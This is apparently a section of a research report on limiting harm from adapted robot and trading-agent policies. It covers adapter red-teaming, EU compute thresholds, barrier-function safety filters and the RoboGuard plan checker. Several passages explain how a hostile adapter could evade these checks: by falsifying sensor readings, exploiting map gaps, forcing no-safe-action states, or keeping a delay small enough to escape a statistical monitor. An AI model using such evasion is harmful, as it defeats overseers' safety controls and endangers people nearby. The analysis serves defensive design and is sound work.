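*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) recommends increasing the attacker's effort until the results stop improving. It also recommends separate tests for environments where actions have lasting effects and environments where the agent can start afresh. On a small budget, the main danger came from methods that usually need fresh starts. A physical robot can rarely start afresh, since a dropped glass stays broken. But a deployer could develop the adapter in a simulator, where every attempt starts afresh, and then load it onto the real robot.

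Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. Published research also covers only part of what a deployer could do.

| Work | Changes to the weights | Changes to the input | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, with some layers frozen or none | None | Small text classifier |
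| Hossain and colleagues | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | One soft-prompt attack | Language models |
| Rosati and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | None | Language models |
| Egler and colleagues | Fine-tuning through a hosted service | None | Language models |
| Goel and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | None | Language models |
| Wei and colleagues | Self-training | Revised written prompts | Software agents |

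None of the six tested a policy that controls movement, and none tested a prefix at deeper layers or a network that rewrites observations.

A developer of robot policies could fill this gap with existing methods. They could choose a few harmless stand-ins for harmful goals and give a test team a fixed budget to try to achieve each one with full fine-tuning, LoRA, a prefix and an input adapter. Henderson and colleagues' measure E could then be used to compare the adapted policy with a new policy trained on the same data. Withholding the pretrained policy would prevent little harm if the new policy does as well, but a much better result from the adapted policy would suggest that releasing the pretrained one could help a harmful deployer.

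### When the law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it was trained. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider: the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

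A small adapter comes nowhere near this. The guidelines take 10²³ arithmetic operations as the rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so a third is at least 3.3 × 10²². An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The eight hours in the Princeton experiment therefore amount to no more than

8 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations,

less than a thousandth of the threshold. At the same price, reaching it would cost over $40,000. The test makes sense as a way to spare small businesses the paperwork of a model developer, but the computing used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

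Most robot policies probably fall outside this rule. The guidelines' criteria are the amount of computing and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A policy that outputs only motor commands doesn't meet the second criterion, though the Commission describes the criteria as indicative, not as a strict definition. A builder who turns a general-purpose vision-language model into a robot policy might count as modifying that model, but would again have to exceed the one-third threshold. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the finished robot.

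According to Wei, California's proposed law SB-1047 would have treated models fine-tuned with less than a certain amount of computing as derivatives of the original, under the same oversight, but the governor vetoed it. Wei also suggests that the cost of a harmful modification could matter in American negligence law, where one test is whether a risk was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to call a misuse unforeseeable if a published test had achieved it for $36. That gives developers a reason to consider cheap adapters before they release a policy, though it would do little to deter a deployer who expects never to be identified.

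## Limits on actions that hold whatever adapter is attached

A robot maker may be able to limit harm without predicting how anyone will adapt the policy. Instead of inspecting the adapter, the maker can put a separate component between the policy and the motors to check each action and correct or block the dangerous ones. If a is the action that the adapted policy chose, and x is the true state of the robot and its surroundings, the motors receive

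a_safe = F(x, a).

F does not depend on how the policy produced a, so the check is the same whether someone retrained every weight, added a LoRA or put an adapter on the input. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), engineers of safety-critical robots rarely trust a learned controller without such a check. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that the check can still stop a dangerous action after defences on the prompt, the camera images or the plan have failed.

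The check has to come last, because if other software can rescale the commands after F approves them, one line of code can undo the protection.

### Fixed limits

The simplest check is a fixed ceiling on force, speed or the size of a financial order. A good test of it is one of the misuse examples that Przystupa and colleagues imagined, a controller that adds extra torque. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot's joint normally works at 25 newton metres of torque and the limit is 40. The check would allow an adapter to add 10, for a total of 35, but would stop the arm if the adapter added 20, for a total of 45. If the check instead cut the command back to 40, it would still let through 15 more than normal.

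A rule about accumulated load can catch the smaller addition. Suppose that the controller records the torque τ once a second and requires that

τₜ₋₅₉ + … + τₜ ≤ 1,800.

A normal minute adds up to 60 × 25 = 1,500. After k seconds with the extra 10, the total is 1,500 + 10k, so the rule stops the arm after about half a minute. That is soon enough to protect a motor from wear, but much too late to protect a person the arm hits in the first second. An attacker who knows the rule could also add 5 indefinitely, since 60 × 30 = 1,800 doesn't exceed the limit. A robot that sometimes lifts heavy parts needs room between its normal load and its limit, and a harmful adapter can use that room too.

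### The smallest safe correction

Fixed limits do not change with the robot's surroundings. Moving forward may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) points out. A safety filter takes the surroundings into account, changing the policy's action only as much as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states.

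Many filters define the safe set with a control barrier function b(x), which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. At each moment the filter looks for the action a that will

minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to ḃ(x, a) ≥ −κb(x).

Here a_policy is the action the policy asked for, ḃ is the rate at which b would change if the robot took action a, and κ is a positive constant that controls how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, b is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, b is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then

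b(x(t)) ≥ b(x(0))e^(−κt),

so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. When the policy's own action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Consider again the cart that an adapter redirected from position 0 to position 3. Suppose that a person is standing at 3 and the cart must not go beyond 2. Then b(s) = 2 − s, and because the action a is the cart's velocity, ḃ = −a. With κ = 1, the condition becomes

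a ≤ 2 − s.

At position 0, the adapted controller commands a velocity of 1 and the filter allows it. At 1.5, the controller still commands 1, but the filter allows only 0.5. The cart slows as it approaches 2 and never reaches the person, although the speed limit alone would not have stopped the cart.

The filter works only if it reads the cart's true position. The adapter subtracts 3 from every reading, so a filter that received the adapter's output would apply a ≤ 2 − (s − 3) = 5 − s and let the cart reach 3. The filter therefore needs its own connection to the sensors, ahead of any adapter.

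### Tests on π0.5

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to π0.5 without retraining the policy. A vision-language model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2 per cent of the control cycle.

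Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their filter solves Poisson's equation to turn a three-dimensional map of the scene into a barrier function, which is smooth, zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Hu and colleagues made by adding obstacles to LIBERO. They ran 50 episodes for each of two obstacle arrangements in 16 tasks, or 1,600 episodes per method, and retested AEGIS under the same conditions.

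| Filter on π0.5 | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters prevented most collisions and raised the completion rate, because a collision often ruins the task. VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks. On one group of tasks, it lowered the completion rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, partly because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

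The simulation made filtering easier because Wilkinson and colleagues gave every method the correct identity of the obstacles and noise-free sensor readings. They also ran VLPSA on a physical arm, which put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, but they report no success rates for the physical robot.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter that must find a moving obstacle in camera images and track it. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of episodes. A physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals are about 7 to 43 per cent and 44 to 86 per cent, so the filter probably helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

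### A policy that works against the filter

None of these experiments used a policy that someone had adapted for harm. π0.5 hit things by accident, so the barrier condition's protection against a hostile adapter is only inferred from the mathematics. The condition holds for any action a policy might propose, but only if the map is correct and the robot can carry out the correction.

An attacker can look for situations where those assumptions fail. VLPSA can't protect an object that its sensors never see, and the object in the gripper may slip outside the volume that the filter expects it to occupy. An accidental collision rate of 8.8 per cent says little about how often a trained adapter could find such gaps. Even without any search, an attacker who could make 25 independent attempts at that rate would have a

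1 − 0.912²⁵ ≈ 0.90

chance of at least one collision.

The filter's response when it can't find a safe action matters even more. Agarwal's version runs the policy's original action and records the event. That may be acceptable with a benign policy, but a hostile adapter could be trained to create situations where the filter finds no safe action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that instead switches to a backup controller whenever it can't confirm that it could recover from the proposed action.

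A filter can also bring the robot to a standstill. In an example from *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy keeps moving the gripper toward an onion while the AEGIS filter keeps pushing it away from nearby bottles. An honest builder would want to fix this, perhaps by retraining the policy. If the policy is harmful, a standstill is usually a good result, although a drone or a walking robot may need something safer than stopping.

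### Rules over whole sequences

Some harms consist of steps that are each acceptable. A robot may be allowed to open a gate and to drive away, but not to leave the gate open when it goes. To enforce this, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier actions or examine the whole plan in advance.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a checker of this kind built for a wheeled robot whose plans came from a language model. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes the resulting constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. RoboGuard then checks whether the proposed plan's whole sequence of steps satisfies those constraints. If it doesn't,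 RoboGuard substitutes a plan that does.

In the experiment, users attacked the robot with deceptive prompts meant to make it behave dangerously. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formal rules, whatever plan the first model proposed. The proof should also apply to a plan from a model with a harmful adapter, but it doesn't cover mistakes the second model makes when it writes the rules.

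The robot's plans consisted of named actions, such as going to a particular place. π0.5 outputs motor commands instead, so a monitor would first have to recognise from the movements that the robot had, for example, opened a gate. Software agents are easier to monitor because their actions are already discrete. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the complete record of an agent's actions against rules, such as one that allows a step only after another has taken place.

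### The delayed purchase

Przystupa and colleagues' other example, an investment agent that delays a purchase, is harder to catch. A broker can cap the size of each order, but a delayed order is no larger than a prompt one. Until the agent buys, it is only waiting, which any sensible rule has to allow. People can detect the delay only by comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what they expected.

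A deadline is the simplest comparison, but it catches only long delays. For shorter ones, the operator needs statistics. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent normally buys an average of m₀ = 2 hours after a signal, with a standard deviation of σ = 2 hours, and that an adapter adds one hour. After n purchases with an average delay of m, the operator can calculate

z = (m − m₀)√n / σ

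and investigate when z reaches 3. A single purchase with a three-hour delay gives z = 0.5, which is unremarkable. If the average stays at three hours, z reaches 3 after 36 purchases. At a cost of £10 for each hour of delay, the client has lost £360 by then.

A more patient attacker can take more. With an added delay of half an hour, z reaches 3 only after 144 purchases, when the loss is 144 × 0.5 × £10 = £720. In general, the expected loss before the alarm is

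9σ²c / δ,

where δ is the added delay and c is the cost per hour. Halving the delay doubles the total loss, though it also spreads it over four times as many purchases.

The operator also needs to know what behaviour to expect. Past records would help, as would a copy of the frozen policy running on the same market data without the adapter. But a legitimate adapter is supposed to change the policy's decisions, so a difference isn't proof of harm. If the fund manager installed the adapter, the client or an independent auditor would have to do the comparison.

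### What a filter can't judge

Someone has to define the safe set, which is unusually easy for collisions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the example of a robot lifting an open bag without spilling its contents, where no simple distance separates safe from unsafe. One learned filter prevented the spill only by stopping the robot from lifting the bag. According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), changing the definition of safety usually requires redesigning or retraining the filter, which is a serious limitation for a robot that can do hundreds of tasks.

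These limits also need exceptions to allow useful work. An arm can't pick up a banana that the filter treats as an obstacle, so Wilkinson and colleagues' physical system removes the objects named in the task from its map of obstacles. Whoever writes the task therefore partly controls what the arm may touch.

In other cases, a safe movement serves a harmful purpose. An arm could put the wrong tablets in a patient's box without touching anything else, and a mobile robot could carry stolen goods without hitting any obstacles. A collision filter would help the machines do these tasks rather than stop them. Filters that clean a policy's observations have the same limitation, since accurate observations can also serve a harmful purpose.

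How far the sensors can be trusted depends on who the attacker is. A malicious supplier whose adapter receives only a copy of the camera feed can't alter the filter's input. An outside attacker who puts an object in front of the camera may be able to cause errors in both the filter and the policy. A deployer who owns the robot could rewire the sensors or remove the filter.

### Keeping the filter in place

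A harmful deployer is less likely to disable a filter that runs somewhere they can't easily reach. A broker can enforce order limits on its own servers, and the owner of a rented robot can put the filter in a locked motor controller. If a motor physically can't produce more than 40 N·m, no software is needed to enforce that limit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to protect such safeguards. It applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, says that manufacturers must:

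- identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption;
- make the machine collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not;
- design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties;
- prevent operators, and the machine itself while it learns, from changing settings or rules where this could create a hazard.

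If a machine's behaviour develops through learning, its control system must also keep it within a defined task and movement space. A manufacturer could meet much of this by locking the filter and leaving the policy open to adaptation, though the Regulation doesn't require that design.

The rule about operators comes closest to addressing a harmful deployer, because the Regulation counts anyone who installs, adjusts or repairs the machine as an operator. But an owner with tools and time could still defeat "adequate" protection, and the evidence log helps investigators only afterwards. The Regulation also excludes weapons, machinery specially designed for the military or police, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. Machines that reached the market under the previous directive before January 2027 can stay on sale.

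More detailed rules for AI are still to come. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation, whose January 2027 start date is unchanged.
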